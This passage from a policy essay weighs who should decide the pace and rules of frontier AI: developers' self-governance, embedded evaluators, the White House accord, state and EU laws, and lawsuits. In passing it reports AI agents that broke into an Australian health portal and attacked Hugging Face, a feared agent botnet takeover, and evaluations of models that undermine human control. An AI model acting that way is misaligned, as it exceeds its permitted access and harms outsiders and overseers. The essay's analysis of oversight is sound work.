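Amodei argues that in the several years Congress can need to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A company, by contrast, can change its training the month after a danger appears.

Developers have done something like this. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. No legislature could have ordered such a slowdown within weeks.

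Public bodies other than legislatures can also act, though. Legislatures usually deal with fast-moving dangers by creating an agency and giving it power to decide, and the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that the executive branch can act against a model very quickly. Developers also create the shortage of time themselves by moving fast, and it would be odd if an industry could gain the right to decide by moving faster than everyone else who might decide.

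A single company can fairly reply that it does not control the speed of the field, and that slowing down would give the public time to catch up. Amodei's September essay makes this point, and adds that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". If so, speed justifies only temporary authority. Governments that take emergency powers normally have to give them up by a set date and answer to a court or parliament for how they used them. Developers have no deadline for giving up their authority, and for most of these decisions they have no court to answer to.

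### Careful developers before the law

The fourth argument matters most for Anthropic, because it explains why people who consider AI dangerous founded a company to build it. Its premise is that others will build powerful AI whatever any one company does. The law currently does little to restrain them. A careful company at the frontier can make its own models safer and influence its competitors, so the world is better off if such a company takes part and makes these decisions than if it leaves them to careless developers.

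In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's influence on its competitors a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its principles.

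He also concedes that the leading company has the most influence on the others but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. A company that races to build more powerful models induces its rivals to do the same, and raising their safety standards to match its own doesn't help much if its own are too low. Mowshowitz also notes Amodei's admission, in a footnote, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place.

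It is also unclear who counts as careful. Every developer can sincerely believe that it is careful and its rivals are not, so the same argument would support every developer's claim. Someone outside the companies would have to compare them, and would then hold some of the authority.

Suppose, though, that Anthropic is the most careful developer. A doctor who comes across a road accident may take charge without anyone's permission, because the alternative is worse, and should hand over to the ambulance crew when it arrives. A careful developer has a similar claim to act for now. But it also contributes to the risk, and its claim obliges it to help establish a body that can take over.

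### The plan to pace the frontier

Amodei's September essay can be read as an attempt to meet that obligation. He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the OpenAI incident. He fears that in six to twelve months a group of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

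Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
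2. **Coordination in democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

A company can take only the first step on its own. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

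METR later found some support for his first reason. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate, so Amodei's phrase "drastically faster" may fit Anthropic better than it fits the industry.

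Altman answered Amodei's call the same day, writing that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed too, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos in January that he thought he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. Agreement on that condition commits a company to little, since no company has to slow down until all of them do.

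The President rejected pacing, and David Sacks, an investor who had served as Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were already free to slow down. Each company does have that freedom through the same ownership on which developers base their claim to decide, and the summer's slower training shows that they can use it. But a company that slows down alone mostly falls behind, and the danger from its rivals remains. Sacks's answer works better as a criticism of developers who wait for others to act than as a reason for governments to do nothing.

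Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, criticized Amodei from the other side in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He considered Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and did not delay. He objected mainly to the first step. Amodei had cited as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse.

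Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money would come from people invested in the company. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

### Embedded evaluators since September

Within a week, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic, 2026). Stanciuc points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it said that pooled or government money would be better. No standards yet exist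 for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for its analysis.

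For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This may well be a good reason, and a public regulator would also have to protect such secrets, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of unpublished evidence. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders could have learned a good deal from that figure about whether the company was pacing itself.

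The terms did improve. An earlier METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was done under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. Under the new terms, METR may tell readers that the company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

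OpenAI took longer and promised less. On 16 November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than what Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but reached the same conclusion about access. He noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention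 Altman's pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work.

People disagree about how independent such groups can be. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Karpf's worry about jobs also has some support. METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a role there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

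Embedded evaluators still have much less independence and power than bank supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who comes in, limit what they may examine, and can end the arrangement. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The evaluators can embarrass a developer, and have already told the public things it would not otherwise know, but they can't make the developer change course. Legislation could keep evaluators inside the companies with the same access, but give a public body the power to appoint them, pay them and act on their findings. Amodei now thinks the law should require embedded evaluators.

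### Boards and trusts

Developers have also built checks into their ownership structures. Amodei argues that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have, and offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, as an example. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board, so that investors alone do not control the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who choose their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

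A trust like this can protect a company's mission from its investors. It does not represent the public, since nobody outside the company chose the trustees or can remove them. Its strength in a crisis is also unknown, because the trustees have never publicly overruled Anthropic's management on a major decision.

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave few details. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Altman returned in under a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

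The directors had the formal authority to remove the chief executive, but the employees and Microsoft had the practical power to bring him back. Altman's supporters can say that the directors acted rashly, explained themselves badly and deserved to lose. They may be right, though the directors' reasons hardly affected the outcome. A board that could not survive dismissing an executive would probably also struggle to halt a training run on which the value of thousands of employees' shares depended.

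Before OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions, including some on safety, which they could do because state law governs charities. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and held about a quarter of its shares. The attorneys general, who are elected, obtained more through OpenAI's unusual structure than its own directors had in 2023.

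### Constitutions for models

A company's constitution for its models, which sets out how they should behave, is a different kind of substitute because it limits the models rather than the company. Anthropic published a long new version of its constitution in January 2026, with reasons for most of its rules, and anyone can read and criticize it.

Gilad Abiri made the best-known criticism in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). Abiri gives Anthropic credit for writing its principles down, since a model trained on thousands of unpublished human ratings would be much harder to criticise. But someone who has read the principles still can't see how the model applied them in a particular answer. More importantly, the principles come from a company. Abiri argues that as AI enters schools, hospitals and courts, its rules begin to work like public authority, and that people have reason to accept such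 authority only if they helped write the rules, so publishing them isn't enough.

One reply is that a "constitution" is just a product specification. Newspapers write their own editorial codes without a vote, and readers who dislike one paper can buy another. This argument is convincing for matters such as tone or how a chatbot handles a religious question. It is less convincing when only a few companies make the most capable models, and it fails for rules that protect people who never use the product. If a model helps someone else build a weapon, the Kenyan farmer can't avoid the danger by choosing a different product.

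In its constitution, Anthropic tells its model to give special weight to the company's decisions because current laws and norms make the company responsible for the model's training and oversight, not because the company has any special wisdom. This claim is more modest than the argument from knowledge, and better. It shows why Anthropic, rather than the model or a user, should be able to correct the model. But the company has this legal responsibility mainly because the law does not assign it to anyone else, which is not the same as the public deciding that Anthropic should write the rules.

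A government that dictated what every model may say could do more damage to free discussion than a dozen private companies with different rules. This supports letting developers write most of their models' constitutions. It doesn't apply to the few rules about weapons, attacks on computer systems or resisting shutdown. Those rules protect outsiders, and a public body could set them without telling models what opinions to express.

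The company also decides what goes into the documents it publishes. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, in the hundreds of pages Anthropic releases on its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

If developers can't authorise themselves, they can at least ask governments for rules, as Amodei does. Critics then suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei has supported only the kind of regulation that gives the company an edge over its rivals.

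One way to test this charge is to ask how each proposal would affect the company making it. The table covers rules Amodei has supported in his three essays.

| Proposed rule | How it could favour Anthropic | What it could cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory outside tests, with a government power to block models | Anthropic already does much of this testing, so rivals would have more to change | A regulator could block its most profitable model |
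| Compulsory embedded evaluators | Anthropic started first | Less control over who comes in and what they publish |
| Limits on the speed of progress | A leader may keep its lead if everyone slows down together | The limits bind the fastest company most |
| Tighter controls on chip exports to China | Chinese competitors get less computing power | Very little |
| Freedom for US states to pass stricter laws | Very little | Many different sets of rules to follow |
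| Full liability for harm, even for companies that obey the rules | Careless rivals might pay more | Lawsuits that compliance would not prevent |

Karpf's suspicion fits the first four rows fairly well. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposed power to block models is also narrow. It would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make those dangers worse, so a regulator could not block a model for threatening people's jobs.

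The last two rows are hard to explain as capture. An industry that writes its own rules usually wants a national law that overrides state laws and shields compliant companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's November essay opposes both provisions. Karpf, writing in September, could not have taken this into account. The proposed tests would also apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so small companies would avoid the costs that large firms often use regulation to impose on them.

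A rule can be good even if it benefits whoever proposed it. A law requiring reliable lift brakes would help a manufacturer that already makes them, as well as everyone who uses lifts. The table can show who gains and who loses from a rule, but someone still has to judge whether it makes people safer. That job should go to officials who can hear from rivals, critics and the people at risk, and who are free to choose remedies the company did not suggest. Karpf mentions one such remedy from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively.

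Karpf also predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. The evidence so far is mixed. The company went ahead with embedded evaluators before any law required them, but it removed most of the key evidence from METR's report and cancelled the check on its computing power. A bill that let the government appoint the evaluators and overrule Anthropic's redactions would test the prediction properly, because it would take away a power the company has already used.

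## The elected officials' claim to decide

Only a legislature could pass such a bill, and elected officials have a straightforward claim to do so. Voters chose them to decide on the public's behalf and can remove them for deciding badly. Officials can also bind every company at once, which no single company, including Anthropic, can do. If these premises hold, elected officials should make the rules for frontier AI, as they already do for aircraft, medicines and banks.

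### A mandate to decide

Few voters have ever chosen a policy on frontier AI. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms. But voters elect a government to deal with whatever comes up, and hardly anyone thinks that a government elected before a pandemic has no right to respond to one. This general mandate can cover an AI law that no candidate mentioned, but it covers a secret decision much less well, because voters can't judge a decision they don't know about.

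Voters' power to remove elected officials is uneven. In November they ended the Republican majorities in Congress, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. But the Constitution bars President Trump from a third term, so voters can punish his party for his decisions on AI but not him. They can also respond only after a mistake, which is little help if it is a catastrophe. Even so, the public has some control over officials through elections, but no vote on who runs OpenAI.

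### Officials who disagree

Elected officials in the White House, both chambers of Congress and the 50 state governments have repeatedly contradicted one another on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December the President pursued much the same aim as the ban through an executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any state laws, because a president can't do that alone.

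The split continued in 2026. In June, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives published a draft AI bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. Illinois imposed such requirements a month later. Its bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the state Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG, a news site on state and local government.

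So anyone who argues from authorisation has to specify which officials they mean. Under the US Constitution, roughly, Congress makes national rules, the president carries them out, and states may make their own where Congress has not overridden them. A president who goes further lacks authority despite having been elected. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had given him no such power.

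The President rejected pacing in September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the President increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and that he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. An elected president is entitled to hold that view and to refuse to propose limits. He can also veto a bill, which Congress could then pass only with two-thirds of both chambers. But Congress has never voted on pacing, so the country has not decided against it. The President's refusal leaves the speed of development to company leaders, several of whom have said it is too fast.

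### A law, an order or an agreement

Officials can act through a statute, an executive order, or a personal agreement between the president and the companies. All three involve someone the voters chose, but some carry much more of the public's authority than others.

| | Statute | Executive order | President's agreement with companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Both chambers and the president, or a state's legislature and governor | The president and officials, who may consult others | The president and the executives he invites |
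| What is public | The text, the votes and most of the debate | The order, though agencies may keep the details secret | Whatever the parties choose to publish |
| Whom it binds | Everyone it covers, including those who object | Federal agencies, and companies only where a statute allows | Nobody directly |
| Who can appeal | Anyone with a legal injury can go to court | The same, and a court can find that the president lacked the power | Nobody, since there is no ruling to appeal against |
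| How it ends | The legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down | Any later president can revoke it in a day | A company stops complying |

An executive order can be useful when a danger is urgent and a statute already gives the president the necessary power, but it is a poor foundation for lasting rules. President Biden's order of October 2023 used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Both men had won an election, and developers' duties changed without a vote in Congress. A president could revoke the June 2026 order just as easily.

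A statute takes longer than executive action and carries more authority because more people have to agree to it, including some who represent voters whose candidate lost the last presidential election. A company that dislikes a law has had a chance to argue against it in public, and it can't just wait for a friendlier president to revoke it.

### The White House accord

The most prominent American response to the summer's incidents was an agreement of the third kind. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the President's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The President published the accord, which has one page of text and one page of signatures, on his own social network.

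Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
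3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

The content of the accord is reasonable. Its first layer covers training and testing, where most of OpenAI's trouble arose. The accord also got six fierce competitors to accept the same text within three weeks of Amodei's call for pacing, which a statute could not have done.

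Auditors who find something wrong report it to the company's own board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee safety owe him their seats. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify any. The President said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, but Görgen notes that he gave it no members, timetable or powers.

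The President called the accord "morally binding", and the companies do have a reason to keep the promise they made. But only the recipient of a promise can release the other side from it. Here the recipient is arguably the President, who also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. If he decided next spring that the audits were slowing the industry down, the public would have no standing to insist on them.

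He also said the accord was "almost like a constitution". A constitution limits the people who hold power, and courts can usually enforce it against them. The accord does not reduce the companies' power and gives courts nothing to enforce. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which describes the accord more accurately.

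Basu reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei had reason to be cautious, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that outside experts would help test their models before release. Like the accord, that promise had no penalties, and it did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

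Other laws could give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives the public, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. California fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. A company that wrote the four layers into its framework would therefore turn a moral duty into a legal one, though the accord does not require it to do so.

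### Laws in three states and Europe

State legislators have gone further than Congress. California enacted a law in September 2025 and New York did so that December. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third state law on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. The European Union's AI Act is older and stricter than the state laws.

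| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours, under a new state oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027 |
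| Illinois | Similar duties, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; keep models secure; document how they were built | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

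As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws that developers already have to obey. None of them lets an official block a release, and the fines are small. Anthropic is seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, and a $1 million penalty would be one two-millionth of that. The laws work mainly by making companies write down what they will do, so that officials, journalists and employees can notice when the companies don't do it.

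The Illinois audit adds a limited outside check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of whether a developer complies with the law. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, so people harmed by a violation can't sue under it.

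European officials have more power. A general-purpose model falls under the Act's strictest duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. The Act has a strong democratic basis, since the directly elected European Parliament passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024 and ministers from the member states approved it. The Commission, which enforces the Act, is further from the voters because national governments nominate its members and the Parliament approves them.

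### Bills in Congress and the fight over state law

Federal legislators have mostly argued about whether to replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

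The two sponsors then rewrote it. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, but the bill explicitly targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

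The bill would do much that the accord does not. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, with the most duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each company in the top tier would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed outside assessor with access to unredacted records at any time. The assessor would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

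The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its use inside the company or even its development. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewing an order would require fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, then challenge it in federal court. Congress would see every order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so the executive could not turn to a vaguer power if a court objected to its use of this one.

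The bill comes close to meeting the requirements of the argument from authorisation. Legislators decide in advance who may stop a model and on what grounds, and both the company and Congress can challenge the official who stops one. The bill is still weak on Dave Karpf's question of who pays, because developers would hire their own assessors, although the government could refuse a licence to an assessor that was too friendly to developers.

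The bill's prospects are uncertain. The last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The White House (2026) has proposed its own national policy framework, which also lacks the force of law. Congress had enacted no frontier AI statute by early December, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Smith thinks the new majorities could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The President could still veto any bill they pass.

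The three laws mostly agree in practice, although developers often complain about the patchwork and have a point when states require different paperwork for the same risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws essentially a national framework, made without federal action. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so companies would find them hard to avoid.

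A voter in Ohio lives under a national standard that legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote, and can't vote against any of them. Congress represents Ohio too, which is a good reason for a federal law to replace state laws where it covers the same danger at least as well. But that doesn't justify canceling state laws without replacing them, as the ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have done.

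### Knowledge and speed

Most legislators know little about training AI models, and Congress made this worse in 1995 by closing its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent technical advice. Companies now supply much of the missing expertise. OpenAI published a complete blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Washington was then searching for an approach and a developer had a full one ready. The day before signing the accord, Amodei brought suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

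Legislators can regulate AI training without understanding its technical details, just as they regulate aviation without knowing how to fly. They can decide how much risk is acceptable and have specialists measure it. The FRONTIER Act divides this work badly in one respect. It would have private assessors, paid by the developers, judge whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is partly a question of values. Congress could instead set the limit itself, as a maximum probability of a disaster of a given size, and have the assessors estimate whether a model exceeds it. The estimates would be rough, but elected officials would have decided how much risk to accept.

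A more serious objection is that lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the maker of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Illinois moved much faster, but its first mandatory audits are more than a year away. By then developers may have replaced their current models several times.

Even if Congress took a long time to pass the FRONTIER Act, the law's emergency orders would let an official respond quickly. But legislators have to pass such a law before the emergency, and so far only the EU has given its officials a clear statutory power to take a dangerous model off the market.

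### Industry money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry also spent heavily on legislative elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, and it favoured a single national policy over state rules. Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mostly on state races. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These figures date from well before the last months of the campaign.

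Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump. Brockman later joined the President in signing the accord, under which OpenAI would police itself. A voter might reasonably wonder whom the agreement serves, since Brockman had helped to fund both the President's political operation and the campaign against state rules. The donation doesn't show that he bought anything, and the President had his own reasons to oppose regulation.

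The effect of all this money is largely unknown. The change of control in Congress is little evidence of it, because Leading the Future backed candidates of both parties. Counting how many of its candidates won would also be misleading, since rich donors often support candidates who would have won anyway. Money can also influence legislators who are never targeted. Any state legislator thinking of sponsoring a frontier AI bill would have noticed when Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress.

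The laws themselves are better evidence, but that evidence is mixed. New York's legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. But months after the threat to Bores, Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a law stronger than New York's or California's.

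Money in politics weakens elected officials' claim to decide, but it doesn't give anyone else that claim. If a company's donations give it too much influence over a legislature, letting the company decide would give it even more. The better remedies are limits on donations, public records of lobbying, and a ban on regulators moving straight into jobs at the companies they oversaw.

### People outside the electorate

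American officials answer to American voters, but frontier AI has already caused damage in other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians could not vote for anyone with power over that agent's training, and the American officials who had some power lost no votes by neglecting Australians.

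Governments with large markets can protect their people to some extent. An American company that wants European customers must follow the AI Act, which gives European voters an indirect say in how the company tests its models. Kenya has no market of that size, and a model never sold in Europe can still harm people there. The argument from authorisation therefore justifies officials in making rules for the companies within their reach and the people who elected them, but not in accepting grave risks on behalf of everyone else.

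### Asking a court to halt development

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, bypassed elected officials and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

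Those warnings give the suit more substance than its ambition suggests. Anthropic told prospective investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few industries describe their own products this way. The plaintiffs will still face obstacles, including a rule that private parties can use California's unfair competition law only if the practice they challenge has already cost them money or property. Fear of a future catastrophe doesn't obviously count.

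Elected legislators banned unfair business practices, deliberately left the term broad and gave courts the job of applying it. That gives judges authority to decide such questions even without a personal mandate from voters. Federal judges are appointed for life, and California's trial judges stand for election, though usually without an opponent. A court must also hear anyone with a valid claim and give reasons for its answer, and it can compel a company to hand over documents. People who can't afford a super PAC may get a better hearing there than in Congress.

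A court order halting a whole field is harder to defend. A judge can decide whether a company broke a law and order it to stop, and another suit against OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face, seeks a similar order under California's anti-hacking law. To halt a whole field, a judge would have to weigh possible cures against possible disasters for people who are not in the courtroom, with no agency to track the results and no power over laboratories in China.

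Dutch courts have faced a similar problem with the oil company Shell. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but could not find a legal standard that set the percentage for a single company. A California judge asked to set the pace of AI would have even less guidance, since no legislature has yet adopted a target.

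A narrower order would be easier to justify. For example, the court could forbid a developer to run tests in which agents can reach the open internet until it shows that it can contain the agents. Legislators who thought the judge had gone too far, or not far enough, could then change the statute.

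## Clashes between the US government and developers in 2026

Twice in 2026, the Trump administration and AI developers both claimed the right to make the same decision. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the military may do with Anthropic's models. In June, officials restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both disputes would be easy to settle if winning an election were enough to give the President the right to decide.

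### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human approving each strike.

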